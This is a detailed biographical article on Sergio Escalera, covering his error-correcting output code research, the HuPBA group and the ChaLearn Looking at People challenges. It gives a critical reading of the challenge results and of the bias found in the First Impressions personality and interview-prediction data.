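# Sergio Escalera, computer vision professor and organizer of ChaLearn challenges

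## Education, university posts and honors

Sergio Escalera is a full professor at the University of Barcelona who works on computer vision, the extraction of information from images and video. He and his students build systems that detect people's bodies in images, track their gestures, recognize their facial expressions and, most disputably, estimate how their personalities come across on camera. He leads the Human Pose Recovery and Behavior Analysis group (HuPBA), which the university shares with the Computer Vision Center (CVC), a research center on the campus of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). Researchers elsewhere are most likely to know him through ChaLearn, a non-profit that runs machine learning competitions. He is its vice-president and leads its series on the visual analysis of humans.

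### Degrees and posts

Escalera took all his degrees at the UAB's engineering school. The University of Barcelona's staff record lists informatics engineering in 2003, a master's in computer vision in 2004 and the doctorate in 2008. He wrote his thesis, *Coding and decoding design of ECOCs for multi-class pattern and object recognition*, at the CVC, but both his supervisors, Petia Radeva and Oriol Pujol, came from the University of Barcelona's department of applied mathematics, where he later made his career. The UAB gave him its 2008 award for the best thesis in computer science, according to his Aalborg University profile.

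The Catalan Institute for Research and Advanced Studies (ICREA) has funded Escalera since 2018. Its yearbook entries list him as an associate professor for 2019 and a full professor for 2020. He also heads the university's degree in informatics.

He has also long been affiliated with Aalborg University in Denmark, first as a visiting professor, then as an adjunct professor and now as a Distinguished Professor. The CVC was already using that last title for him in August 2022. His own website's biography, *Sergio Escalera*, is the only source for its starting year, 2021, and for two other roles, research line director at the CVC and co-director of Catalonia's interuniversity master's in computer vision. He has also been a visiting professor at TU Delft and an adjunct at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya and at Dalhousie University in Canada.

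The institutional profiles share whole sentences with one another and with his website. They presumably derive from a text he supplied, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Error-correcting output codes

Escalera's doctoral research, which had little to do with people, addressed how to sort things into many classes when some of the best learning algorithms of the day could only separate two. The obvious solution is to train one classifier per class ("stop sign or not?", "yield sign or not?") and pick the class with the highest score. This often works, but it has no way to correct a classifier's mistake.

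In 1995 Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, borrowed a remedy from communications engineering. Engineers who send data over a noisy line add redundant digits, so that the receiver can repair a few corrupted ones. Here each class gets a codeword, a string of ones and zeros, and a separate two-class classifier learns each position in the string. There are seven ways to split four classes into two groups, hence seven classifiers. Under Dietterich and Bakiri's rule for writing the strings, four traffic signs would get these:

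| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yield | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Speed limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No entry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each column defines the task of one classifier. Classifier 1 separates stop signs from everything else, and classifier 2 separates stop and no-entry signs from yield and speed-limit signs. Any two rows differ in exactly four places.

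Suppose the camera sees a yield sign and classifier 2 gets it wrong, so the outputs are 0100111 instead of 0000111. That string matches no row, but it is one digit away from yield, three from stop and no entry, and five from speed limit, so the system still outputs "yield". If classifier 4 is also wrong, the string becomes 0101111, which is two digits away from yield, stop and no entry, so the result is a guess. In general, if every two codewords differ in at least d places, the code can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. With one classifier per class, d is 2, so the code can't correct any errors.

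All of this depends on the classifiers failing more or less independently. If two columns are nearly the same, their classifiers will make the same mistakes and the redundancy won't help. In Dietterich and Bakiri's tests with decision trees, the codes still did significantly better than an ordinary many-class tree on six of eight problems and tied on the other two. But the coded version was much larger. For letter recognition, the ordinary tree had 2,353 leaves, while the coded version's 207 trees had 332,383 in total.

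Codes of this sort do not depend on the data. In his thesis, Escalera aimed to adapt both the coding (choosing which splits to learn) and the decoding (comparing the answers with the codewords) to the problem at hand. In its notice of the thesis, the Computer Vision Center (2008) lists tests on handwritten symbols, traffic signs, ultrasound images of blood vessels and data on Chagas disease, among others.

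Some of a code's splits are too hard for the underlying classifier, for instance when a class consists of several separate clumps. In *Subclass problem-dependent design for error-correcting output codes*, Escalera Guerrero, Tax and colleagues (2008) broke such classes into subclasses and built the code over those. The benefit grew with the amount of training data. Forest-ECOC (2007) adds redundancy by taking its splits from several binary trees of classes, where an earlier design used one. ECOC-ONE (2008, with Pujol as first author) starts from any existing code and uses held-out data to add classifiers for classes that are still hard to separate.

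Decoding became harder once researchers let a classifier ignore some of the classes. The entries in the table are then +1, −1 or 0, with 0 meaning "do not care", and the standard count of mismatches treats every 0 as half an error. A class with four zeros in its codeword therefore has two errors counted against it even if every classifier trained on that class answers correctly. Escalera, Pujol and Radeva's *On the decoding process in ternary error-correcting output codes* addresses this problem. Their solution, which they also presented in *Loss-Weighted Decoding for Error-Correcting Output Coding* (2008), weights each classifier's output for a class by how often it got that class right in training. Zeros get no weight, and the weights in every codeword add up to one, so classes are not penalized for having zeros. *Error-Correcting Output Codes Library* (Escalera, Pujol and Radeva, 2010)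 presents their free software, which includes this method and offers seven ways of coding and nine of decoding.

Escalera supervised the doctorate of Miguel Angel Bautista, whose work led to a later paper, *Error-Correcting Factorization* (Bautista, Pujol and colleagues, 2015). Many designs favored splits that were easy to learn, which gave the least protection to the classes most often confused. *Error-Correcting Factorization* gives those classes the most protection. A matrix D, set by the user or computed from the training data, holds the desired similarity between the codewords of each pair of classes, low for classes that are easy to confuse. The algorithm then looks for a table of codewords X, with entries +1 and −1, that minimizes the squared difference between D and XXᵀ. Each entry of XXᵀ is the number of places where two codewords agree minus the number where they differ. On an artificial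 problem with 14 classes, twelve classifiers designed this way reached 77.12 percent accuracy, compared with 66.45 percent for twelve with random codes and 49.53 percent for one classifier per class.

The method can also work with very few classifiers, such as six for a set of 36 traffic signs. At most 32 six-digit codewords can all differ from one another in at least two digits, so among 36 at least one pair differs in a single digit and has no protection against an error in that digit. The design gives control over which pairs those are.

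### The HuPBA group

By the time of that paper, most of Escalera's work was about people. In an article from around 2013 in the magazine *ERCIM News*, signed with both his surnames, Escalera Guerrero, he dates HuPBA's main project to 2009. The project aimed to recover human poses from ordinary images, depth maps, thermal cameras and motion sensors, in bad light, at low resolution or with part of the body hidden, and then to analyze behavior over time. The Computer Vision Center's *Human Pose Recovery and Behavior Analysis* page still lists multi-class classification among the group's interests, along with face analysis and health systems.

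Escalera's former supervisor Pujol, Bautista, Albert Clapés, Antonio Hernández-Vela, Xavier Pérez-Sala, Víctor Ponce and Miguel Reyes were early members of the group. The Fundació Bosch i Gimpera's *Human pose recovery and behavior analysis group* page also lists Xavier Baró and Jordi Gonzàlez, among others, and names Escalera as principal researcher. Bautista, Pérez-Sala, Ponce and Reyes finished doctorates under him between 2015 and 2017.

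Much of the early funding was for care projects. In 2012 Spain's institute for the elderly and social services funded Mediminder, a home assistance system for people with dementia and Alzheimer's disease, with Escalera as principal investigator. The foundation of the bank La Caixa paid for a related project, ReMedi, under Pujol. The system used depth cameras and accelerometers to recognize who was in a room, what they were doing and which objects were nearby. It could then play a reminder, or alert a relative or specialist if something looked dangerous. In 2014 the group was a subcontractor on a cognitive rehabilitation project for children with acquired brain injury, which used games controlled by eye movement.

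Escalera describes several other applications in the same article. One tracked a signer's hands and arms and translated 20 signs of Spanish Sign Language into words. Another, built with the Taulí hospital, summarized the behavior of children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder for their psychiatrists, and a third measured posture and range of movement for physiotherapists. He writes that trials in sports centers showed the posture system to be reliable, but he gives no accuracy figures for any of these systems, and a vocabulary of 20 signs is far too small to translate a conversation. The group's win in the human layout contest of the 2010 PASCAL challenge, where teams had to locate the parts of people's bodies in photographs, is better evidence of its technical standing in those years.

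The University of Barcelona names Escalera as co-founder of two companies, PhysicalTech and Care Respite, and lists patents or registered software for posture analysis, hand gestures and remote monitoring of a person.

### Honors

Escalera has twice received an ICREA Acadèmia grant, which lets lecturers at Catalonia's public universities teach less and do more research. He first received it in 2018. It was renewed for another five years in the 2023 call, which made 40 awards, according to the Computer Vision Center's notice *Dr Antonio Lopez and Dr Sergio Escalera have received the "ICREA Academia"*.

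According to Aalborg University, Escalera became a Fellow of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, in 2019 and received an Amazon Research Award, a grant the company makes to academics, in 2020. He belongs to ELLIS's program on human-centric machine learning, and the ELLIS page *Sergio Escalera* lists bias and fairness, ethics, privacy and assistive technology among his topics. The Computer Vision Center's *Dr Sergio Escalera receives the IAPR fellow award 2022* reports that the International Association for Pattern Recognition elected him a Fellow in 2022 for contributions to pattern recognition and human behavior analysis. The association presented the award on August 24 at its conference in Montréal. Only his own biography lists fellowships of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association and the International Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance.

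Escalera had more than 300 publications according to ICREA's entry for 2020, and more than 400 by his own count in early 2026. The CVC also points to a Stanford University ranking that places him in the top 2 percent of scientists in artificial intelligence and image processing by citations. Such rankings probably overrate anyone who organizes competitions, since every team that uses the data has reason to cite the organizers.

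### The nominated paper

Escalera's biographies also mention a nomination for the best paper award at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, but don't name the paper. Ohio State University's *Future of Ohio State Computer Vision Research So Bright it Needs Shades* (2020) gives the title. The paper was one of 26 nominated from more than 6,500 submissions, and it did not win.

In *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020) propose using a neural network's internal behavior on its training images to estimate how much worse it does on new ones. Developers measure this gap with a test set, but if they keep adjusting the network until it does well on that set, the set stops being a fair test. A third party can keep the test images secret, but this is expensive and gives results only occasionally.

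The procedure treats groups of artificial neurons as points in a space. It feeds the training images through the network and measures how strongly the activity of each pair of points is correlated. It links the most strongly correlated pairs first, then gradually relaxes the threshold to add more links. The links form loops around holes, which later links fill in. Each hole therefore has a threshold at which it appears and another at which it disappears. Averaged over the holes, the difference between these thresholds is the "life", λ, and their midpoint is the "midlife", μ. A linear formula, c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃, estimates the gap between training and test performance. Subtracting this estimate from the training performance gives the predicted test performance.

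Longer-lived holes were associated with a smaller gap (an average correlation of −0.76) and later holes with a larger gap (0.82). The prediction was off by an average of 8.45 percentage points for recognizing objects, 5.52 for facial muscle movements and 4.60 for labeling every pixel of a street scene or photograph. Corneanu and colleagues say this is as accurate as using a labeled test set.

That is hard to accept, because rival networks often differ by much less than eight points, so an estimate this rough could not rank them. Setting the formula's constants also requires networks whose gap has already been measured with test data. The averages come from trials in which the formula had been fitted using other results on the same datasets. When Corneanu and colleagues withheld an entire object dataset, the average error ran from 4.79 to 22.46 points, depending on the network and the dataset.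 The correlation between the shape of a network's activity and its tendency to overfit is the more reliable finding. The team itself advises developers to keep using secret test sets where they have them.

The paper ends with a clear account of who did what. Ciprian Corneanu and Aleix Martinez of Ohio State had the main ideas, derived the algorithms and wrote the text. Corneanu ran the experiments with Escalera and Meysam Madadi. Escalera shares in the honor partly as a teacher, since he had supervised Corneanu's master's thesis and Madadi's doctorate.

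From 2022 to 2025, Escalera co-supervised a doctoral project at Aalborg called "Are you sure?", on trustworthy computer vision. One of the project's 2025 papers is about recognizing images unlike those a model was trained on. Other work from that year covers detecting falls with depth cameras and removing training data from finished models. He is also a supervisor in REPAI, an Aalborg project on responsible AI that runs until August 2027.

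## Running the Looking at People challenges

ChaLearn's competitions depend on secret test sets, which Escalera tried to do without in his nominated paper. Isabelle Guyon, a machine learning researcher who had worked at AT&T Bell Labs, founded ChaLearn in 2011, according to the BBVA Foundation's *Isabelle Guyon*. She and her colleagues date their first contest to 2003.

In slides from around 2015, titled *ChaLearn HEP competitions*, Guyon describes ChaLearn as a California non-profit that ran three or four challenges a year, funded by government grants and company sponsorship. The challenges covered automatic machine learning, causality, particle physics and the visual analysis of people, which was the subject of the Looking at People (LAP) series. Escalera was then one of ten directors, and Gideon Dror was vice-president, the post Escalera now holds. According to Aalborg University, Escalera's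 role at ChaLearn began in 2014.

### How a challenge works

The organizers start with a task and collect recordings for it. For a 2013 contest on Italian gestures, they filmed 27 people with Kinect, a Microsoft game camera that records depth as well as color, and marked which gesture, if any, each frame showed. *ChaLearn Looking at People* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes the labeling of a later, larger set. Software estimated where each gesture began and ended, and people corrected the estimates. The team also had to merge gestures that looked alike but came from different vocabularies. Two raised fingers, for example, can be the V of victory, an Indian mudra or the Chinese sign for the number two.

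The organizers then split the data into three parts. Teams receive the training part with labels and the validation part without them. They submit predictions for the validation part and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Scores on the test part decide the winner and stay secret until the contest ends. In *Challenge design roadmap* (2024), Escalante, Guyon and colleagues recommend judging one final entry per team on data no team has had before, since teams can overfit a visible leaderboard just as developers can overfit a test set they reuse.

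The 2013 results show that a leaderboard can be misleading. The team with the lowest validation error, 13.7 percent, came fifteenth of 17 on the test data, with an error of 83.8 percent. An increase that large may owe more to a faulty final submission than to overfitting. By contrast, the runner-up's error fell from 46.2 percent in validation to 15.4 percent on the test data.

In 2014 the process took seven months. ChaLearn opened the contest on February 10, released the encrypted test data on May 1, and published the results on June 10 and the test labels on June 20 (ChaLearn, 2014). The top three teams in each track could present their systems at a workshop in September and submit longer papers to a journal. Organizers ask for the leading teams' code and rerun it before they announce a winner. In the first gesture challenge, teams could deposit their software before the final data came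 out, which guarded against anyone labeling the test videos by hand. Guyon recommends modest prizes totaling about $5,000 to $10,000.

### The rounds from 2011 to 2017

*ChaLearn Looking at People* (Escalera, Baró and colleagues, 2017) reviews the series up to 2016. The table combines results from that review and from Wan and colleagues, with some figures corrected from other papers by the organizers. "Overlap" scores run from 0 to 1 (perfect). The last column gives the first author of the organizers' paper, a rough guide to who led the round.

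| Year | Task | Data | Winner | Score | First author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Gestures from one example | 54,000 gestures | Alfonso Nieto Castañón | 7.1% error | Guyon |
| 2013 | 20 Italian gestures | 13,858 gestures | IVA MM | 12.8% error | Escalera |
| 2014 | Body pose | 124,761 limbs | ZJU | 0.194 overlap | Escalera |
| 2014 | 11 actions | 235 performances | CUHK-SWJTU | 0.507 overlap | Escalera |
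| 2014 | 20 Italian gestures | 13,858 gestures | LIRIS | 0.850 overlap | Escalera |
| 2015 | 11 actions | 235 performances | MMLAB | 0.539 overlap | Baró |
| 2015 | Apparent age | 5,000 photographs | CVL ETHZ | 0.265 error | Escalera |
| 2016 | Apparent age | 8,000 photographs | OrangeLabs | 0.241 error | Escalera |
| 2016 | 249 gestures, one per clip | 47,933 gestures | FLiXT | 56.9% correct | Escalante |
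| 2016 | 249 gestures, continuous | 47,933 gestures | ICT_NHCI | 0.287 overlap | Escalante |
| 2017 | 249 gestures, one per clip | 47,933 gestures | ASU | 67.7% correct | Wan |
| 2017 | 249 gestures, continuous | 47,933 gestures | ICT_NHCI | 0.610 overlap | Wan |

Guyon led the first challenge with Vassilis Athitsos, Hugo Jair Escalante and others. Escalera did not co-write either paper that the 2017 review cites for that challenge. He was last of eight authors on the paper for the spring 2015 round, a position that often goes to the senior researcher, and sixth of ten on Wan's paper.

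The first challenge, described by Escalera, Athitsos and Guyon in *Challenges in multimodal gesture recognition* (2016), simulated a user teaching a computer a few personal gestures. Each batch of videos showed one person making 100 gestures from a vocabulary of 8 to 12, such as diving or volleyball referee signals. The system was given one labeled example of each gesture and had to identify the rest. The score was the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the system's answer into the true sequence, divided by the number of gestures. For example, answering 3, 2 when the true sequence was 1, 2, 4 counted as two errors.

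Nieto Castañón won both rounds, cutting the error rate to 10 percent and then to 7.1 percent, compared with about 60 percent for the organizers' first baseline and about 2 percent for people. His program used only the depth images and ran almost in real time on a laptop. The 2017 review lists more than 60,000 gestures in the data, but Wan and colleagues give 54,000, which matches the 540 batches of 100.

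In 2013 the organizers made the task harder by testing the systems on people who were not in the training videos. Each video lasted one to two minutes and contained 8 to 20 gestures from the vocabulary and others from outside it. The people spoke Italian as they gestured, and the three best teams used the sound to locate the gestures, so the contest was partly a test of speech recognition. For 2014 the organizers reused the recordings without the sound.

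They also changed the scoring measure to the overlap between the prediction and the truth. If a gesture lasts from frame 1 to frame 100 and a system detects it from frame 21 to frame 120, the two intervals share 80 of the 120 frames they cover together, an overlap of 0.67. In the pose track, they measured the overlap in the pixels of each limb. In their results paper, *ChaLearn Looking at People Challenge 2014*, the organizers call the results in all three tracks outstanding, though the winning pose score was low, at 0.194.

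The action contest was very small. *Action and Gesture Temporal Spotting with Super Vector Representation*, by the winners, Peng, Wang and colleagues, reports 135 actions for training and 52 for the final test. They beat the second team by 0.507 to 0.501, a gap that means little with 52 test actions.

The 2017 review gives the winner of the 2015 action contest a score of 0.855, but the organizers' 2016 survey gives 0.5385, with 0.5239 for the runner-up. The lower figure is much more plausible given the previous year's 0.507. The review's table also lists the same team winning with the same score, 0.9349, in two different contests, one on recognizing cultural events such as Carnival and Oktoberfest and the other on spotting accessories like glasses or hats, so its results for both are best left aside.

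Wan and colleagues made the data for the 249-gesture contests by relabeling most of the 2011 recordings. One track used clips of single gestures, while the other required systems to identify gestures and find where each one began and ended. The 2016 winner identified 56.9 percent of the single gestures, compared with 24.2 percent for the baseline. The 2017 winner reached 67.7 percent, but that year's baseline reached 67.3 percent and beat every other team.

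The score in the continuous track more than doubled in a year, from 0.287 to 0.610. It is hard to know how well this carries over to new people, because the test set had thousands of gestures but only two people, and the validation set also had only two. In 2017, the AMRL team led the eventual winner on validation, 0.596 to 0.516, but lost on the test, 0.595 to 0.610, and might well have won with a different pair of people.

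Another weakness of the overlap score is that a team can't tell from a low score whether it misplaced the gestures or misidentified them. Wan and colleagues therefore added a measure of the boundaries alone. Their own method, which tracks the body's joints from frame to frame, scored 0.964 on this measure, compared with 0.892 for the best earlier method. They call this an absolute improvement of 8.1 percent, but that is the relative improvement, and the absolute improvement is 7.2 percentage points.

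### Scoring a guess about age

For the age contests, the organizers asked many people to guess the age of the person in each photograph, first through Facebook and later also through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Systems had to predict the average guess, called the apparent age, and not the person's real age. If the guesses have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a prediction x has the error

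1 − exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

If the mean guess is 30, the standard deviation is 4 and the system predicts 34, the squared difference is 16 and 2σ² is 32. The error is then 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 0.39. The same prediction would have an error of only 0.12 if the viewers had disagreed more, with a standard deviation of 8, and 0.86 if the standard deviation were 2. The error never exceeds 1, which limits how much one very wrong prediction can affect a team's average.

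Under the formula, a winning error of 0.265 corresponds to a miss of about 0.78 standard deviations, or 3.1 years where the standard deviation is 4. The 2016 winner's error of 0.241 corresponds to about 3.0 years. The improvement is small, and the two contests used different sets of photographs.

The age challenge scored systems on how closely they matched viewers' guesses, so a system could get a perfect score by repeating the viewers' mistakes about people's real ages. Escalera and his colleagues used the same design for personality in their 2016 First Impressions contests.

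### Did deep learning take over?

In the 2017 review, Escalera and colleagues present the series as a record of deep learning's rise. They write that no entrant used deep learning in the first challenge, although a deep learning program at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had helped fund the challenge. They report that deep learning won in 2013 and gave the best results in all three tracks in 2014.

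The claim about 2013 is wrong. In a survey published a year before the claim, Escalera and colleagues reported that the winning team analyzed the sound with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences that speech researchers had used for decades. The team compared body movements using dynamic time warping, which stretches one sequence to match another. The second and third teams relied mainly on decision trees. The best entry that they label as deep learning came seventh, with nearly twice the winner's error.

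In 2014 deep learning clearly won one track, gestures. Natalia Neverova and her colleagues combined a neural network with a simpler model made of randomized decision trees. In *ModDrop* (2015), they reported a lead of 1.61 percentage points and a score of 0.870 for a later version. The second team used boosting, an older method that combines many weak classifiers.

Older methods won the action track. Peng and colleagues, who placed first, tracked points through the video, summarized the points' motion and surroundings in a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector, and classified it with a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a flat boundary. The second and third teams also used point tracks and support vector machines.

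The review cites *Multi-View Super Vector for Action Recognition* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2014) for the pose winner. That paper uses a statistical mixture model to recognize actions, not poses, so the citation is probably a mistake and the pose winner's method remains unclear.

In 2015, the winners of the action challenge still used Fisher vectors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) also tried deep networks in *Exploring Fisher Vector and Deep Networks for Action Spotting*, but the organizers' survey lists a support vector machine as the winning entry's classifier.

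The results changed later that year. Deep networks won both age contests, and in 2016 they won both 249-gesture tracks. They did take over, but later and less evenly than the review claims. The size of the data may be part of the reason, since deep networks usually need many examples. The action contest offered 135, whereas the 2016 contest offered 35,878 single gestures for training.

The review also says that systems had reached human level in several Kinect tasks by 2015. The results of ChaLearn's own gesture contests don't support this. In the first challenge, the winner made more than three times as many errors as people do.

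### Platforms, books and advice to organizers

A challenge needs a website that accepts entries, scores them and keeps the test labels hidden. ChaLearn used Kaggle for the first gesture contest and CodaLab for the 2014 round. Microsoft and Stanford University set up CodaLab in 2013. According to CodaLab, Percy Liang of Stanford led its development, working with Microsoft Research. Aalborg University overstates Escalera's part in the original platform by calling him "co-creator" of CodaLab. ChaLearn joined in 2014 to help develop the part that runs competitions, and Guyon has led that project at Université Paris-Saclay since 2015.

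Adrien Pavao is first author of the 2022 paper on CodaLab's competition platform, and Escalera is sixth of eight. On the paper about its successor, Codabench, Zhen Xu is first and Escalera is second of eight. "Co-creator" therefore suits Codabench better, though a list of authors doesn't show who designed the system or wrote the code. Codabench runs standing benchmarks as well as competitions, and version 1 has been open to everyone since August 2023. On both platforms, teams can submit a program instead of its answers. The server runs the program in isolation, and the team doesn't get access to the test data.

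The Aalborg profile also calls Escalera a co-founder of the competition track at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The track began in 2017, and the fact that he and Markus Weimer edited the book on that first edition, *The NIPS '17 Competition*, supports the claim. He, Guyon and Escalante edit the Springer Series on Challenges in Machine Learning, which began in 2017 and collects papers from competitions. One volume is Escalera, Guyon and Athitsos's *Gesture Recognition*. The organizers also edited a journal issue on gestures, with 18 papers, and one on human pose and behavior, with 17.

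Two of Escalera's closest ChaLearn colleagues wrote the 2024 guide to challenge design, though he did not. Escalante and colleagues tell organizers to choose one main question and one score for it, try a simple method on the problem first, and set aside enough test data for a stable ranking. The 2014 action contest had too little test data for that.

The guide also includes machine learning researcher Frank Hutter's criticism of competitions. Teams can usually change everything at once, from how they prepare the data to how they combine models. Hutter argues that the team with the most people and engineering drive therefore often wins, and that it is often unclear why one entry beat another. He proposes separate contests for each part of a system, with everything else held fixed. His criticism fits the LAP series well. The ranking in the 2014 gesture contest, for instance, can't show how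 much the neural network and the decision trees each contributed to the result of Neverova's team.

### Rounds since 2017

Later rounds moved further from gestures. ChaLearn lists a 2017 contest on explaining judgments of personality, followed by a 2020 contest on detecting people without revealing their identity and another on fairness in face recognition. In ChaLearn's *2020 NeurIPS competition*, teams had to reconstruct clothing in three dimensions, including its texture.

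In 2022 the series added data sets of thermal images recorded over a long period and of Spanish Sign Language, which was also the subject of one of Escalera's early systems. UPAR, on recognizing pedestrians' attributes, followed in 2023. Its second edition, for a conference in January 2024, is the most recent data set on ChaLearn's list. Escalera was also involved in the 2023 NeurIPS competition on machine unlearning.

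## Judging personality and emotion from video, and his warnings about it

Like the age contests, Escalera's personality contests asked systems to reproduce viewers' guesses. They dealt with apparent personality, the traits that viewers attribute to someone, whereas psychologists usually measure personality with questionnaires that people answer about themselves. Psychologists most often describe personality by the "big five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and moodiness). *First Impressions* (Jacques Junior, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2018), a survey with Escalera as last author, treats behavior as a function of the person and the situation, B = f(P, S), and apparent personality as a function of the observer as well, A = f(P, S, O).

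Such impressions have consequences whether or not they are right. Jacques Junior and colleagues cite an experiment in which quick judgments of candidates' competence from their faces alone predicted 72.4 percent of US Senate results. They also cite research showing that people would often predict others' characteristics more accurately if they ignored appearance.

### The First Impressions data

Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues (2016), with Escalera again as last author, describe in *ChaLearn LAP 2016* how the team built the data set. They downloaded 13,951 YouTube videos, favoring question-and-answer videos in which people talk straight to the camera. After removing unsuitable ones, they used software to cut the rest into 15-second clips that showed a single face. A second check by hand left 10,000 clips from 3,060 videos.

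The organizers considered giving people personality tests but concluded that the results would be biased and variable, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips in pairs. They told the workers to imagine that they were human resources specialists screening candidates whose competence the company had already checked. For each pair, the workers chose who seemed more friendly, authentic, organized, comfortable and imaginative, one word for each trait ("comfortable" was the opposite of neurotic). They also chose whom they would rather interview. About 2,500 workers compared 321,684 pairs, so each clip appeared in about 64 comparisons.

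A harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two people seems friendlier, which is why the organizers preferred comparisons to marks out of ten. They turned the choices into scores with a Bradley-Terry-Luce model. If clips i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ for a trait, the probability that a viewer picks j is

1 / (1 + exp(−(sⱼ − sᵢ)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. The fitted scores are the ones that make the workers' actual choices most likely, and the contest then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

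This removes differences in how harshly the raters judge, but not prejudices they share. If most of them are prejudiced against a group, collecting more comparisons will only measure that prejudice more precisely. Jacques Junior and colleagues also object to the usual practice of averaging observers' impressions, because each impression depends on the observer. Their objection also applies to this data set, which gives each clip one score per trait.

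No two workers saw the same pair, so the organizers later had 12 people judge the same 100 pairs to see how much they agreed. In *Explaining First Impressions*, Escalante, Kaya and colleagues (2018) report the result as entropy, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are evenly split. Entropy ranged from 0.72 for "organized" to 0.85 for "imaginative", which correspond to splits of about 80 to 20 and 72 to 28 if "don't know" answers are left out. People agreed more than chance would predict, but on many pairs a sizable minority gave the opposite answer.

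### What the scores mean

The 2017 review of the LAP series lists an accuracy of 0.4025 for NJU-LAMDA, which won the first round, and 0.913 for BU-NKU, which won the second a few weeks later. The organizers used different scales for the two rounds, so the higher score does not mean that the systems became twice as good.

The first scale is one minus the ratio of the system's mean absolute error to the error from always guessing the average. If a system misses the viewers' score by 0.09 on average, and guessing the average misses by 0.12, the system gets 1 − 0.09/0.12, or 0.25. The second scale is one minus the mean absolute error, so the same system gets 0.91. A team called evolgen came second in the first round with 0.3992 on the first scale, and its method scores 0.9121 on the other.

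The first round's published figures are also inconsistent. Ponce-López and colleagues write that always guessing the average would score 0, yet they give randomly shuffled predictions a score of 0.093. Shuffled predictions contain no information about individual clips, so they should do no better than guessing the average. A score of 0 probably corresponds to something other than guessing the average, so the winner's 0.4025 doesn't show that it removed 40 percent of the error.

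The simpler scale is safer, but it makes weak systems look good. In *Final Ranking Leaderboard & Paper Writing*, a post on the contest's forum, vponcel (2016) lists the second round's top three as BU-NKU with 0.913, evolgen with 0.912 and pandora with 0.9103. Guessing the average every time would score about 0.881, according to Escalante and colleagues' figures for the same data set. BU-NKU's average error was therefore 0.087, about 27 percent lower than the 0.119 from guessing the average. That is real progress, but far less than "91 percent accurate" suggests.

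Even this may overstate how well the systems would judge strangers. The organizers split the data into training and test sets by clip rather than by person, and 84 percent of the test clips came from videos that also supplied training clips. Scores for clips from the same video tended to be similar, with an average standard deviation of 0.068. A system could therefore have done well partly by recognizing people it had already seen.

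### Predicting who gets an interview

The 2017 contest used the workers' answers to the last question, about whom they would rather interview. In the first stage, systems predicted each person's score for "invite to an interview". In the second, the systems had to explain their predictions in words. The organizers called the contest a "coopetition" because it rewarded teams for sharing code that others found useful.

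Seventy-two participants registered for the first stage and four made valid submissions.

| Entry | Interview score | Average miss | Change from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BU-NKU | 0.9209 | 0.079 | 33% less error |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.9162 | 0.084 | 29% less |
| PML | 0.9157 | 0.084 | 29% less |
| ROCHCI | 0.9018 | 0.098 | 17% less |
| Always guessing the average | 0.8817 | 0.118 | – |
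| FDMB | 0.8721 | 0.128 | 8% more |

The figures come from Escalante and colleagues, who give the formula for the normalized scale but report scores on the simpler one. They also tested an easier task, predicting whether a person's score was above or below average. Chance is about 50 percent, and the BU-NKU system got 77.1 percent right. A version that used only the first frame of the clip, with no sound, still got 71.15 percent, so most of what the full system could predict was available from a single still picture. This is a serious problem for a hiring tool, though it fits psychologists' findings on how fast people form impressions.

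Only two teams finished the second stage. BU-NKU marked each predicted trait as high or low and fed the five results into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in "invite" or "do not invite". A program then turned the path through the tree into sentences. One woman got an invitation "due to her high apparent agreeableness and non-neuroticism impression". The team reports that the tree was 94.2 percent accurate. That figure probably describes the data used to build the tree, since the full system was 77.1 percent accurate on test data.

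The other team, TUD from Delft University of Technology, built a system simple enough to explain directly. It measured facial movements, the number of words spoken and the difficulty of the language, and combined them with linear regression. Its reports showed, for example, that a speaker had used 47 words, more than 62 percent of the people in the training data did, and that more words usually raised the score. TUD gave up accuracy for this openness, scoring 0.8877 for the interview prediction, only 5 percent less error than guessing the average.

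A jury scored the explanations from 0 to 5 and declared a tie, although BU-NKU had the higher mean, 3.56 against 3.16. BU-NKU led on how well the text helped a reader understand the model (3.83 to 2.40), while TUD led on creativity (3.40 to 2.67). The paper that reports these results has 17 authors, including members of both teams and Escalera, who is listed fourth.

The jury judged whether the explanations were clear and sensible, not whether they were true. BU-NKU's explanations have a deeper weakness, which is that they explain one impression by another. The same workers rated the traits and chose the interviewee on the same screen, and the trait scores account for about 91 percent of the variation in the interview scores. Telling someone that the system invited her because she seemed agreeable doesn't explain what in her face or voice made her seem agreeable, or whether that has anything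 to do with the job.

### Bias in the ratings

The team also looked for prejudice in its own data. Escalante and colleagues found that 56.0 percent of women had above-average interview scores, compared with 49.5 percent of men. The share was 56.2 percent for people labeled Asian, 53.9 percent for Caucasians and 44.4 percent for African Americans. Women's chances of an above-average score were highest at ages 19 to 24 and then fell, while men's rose with age. The winning system had learned the raters' preferences about age and sex, and its predictions showed much the same pattern, except that women's chances peaked at 25 to 32.

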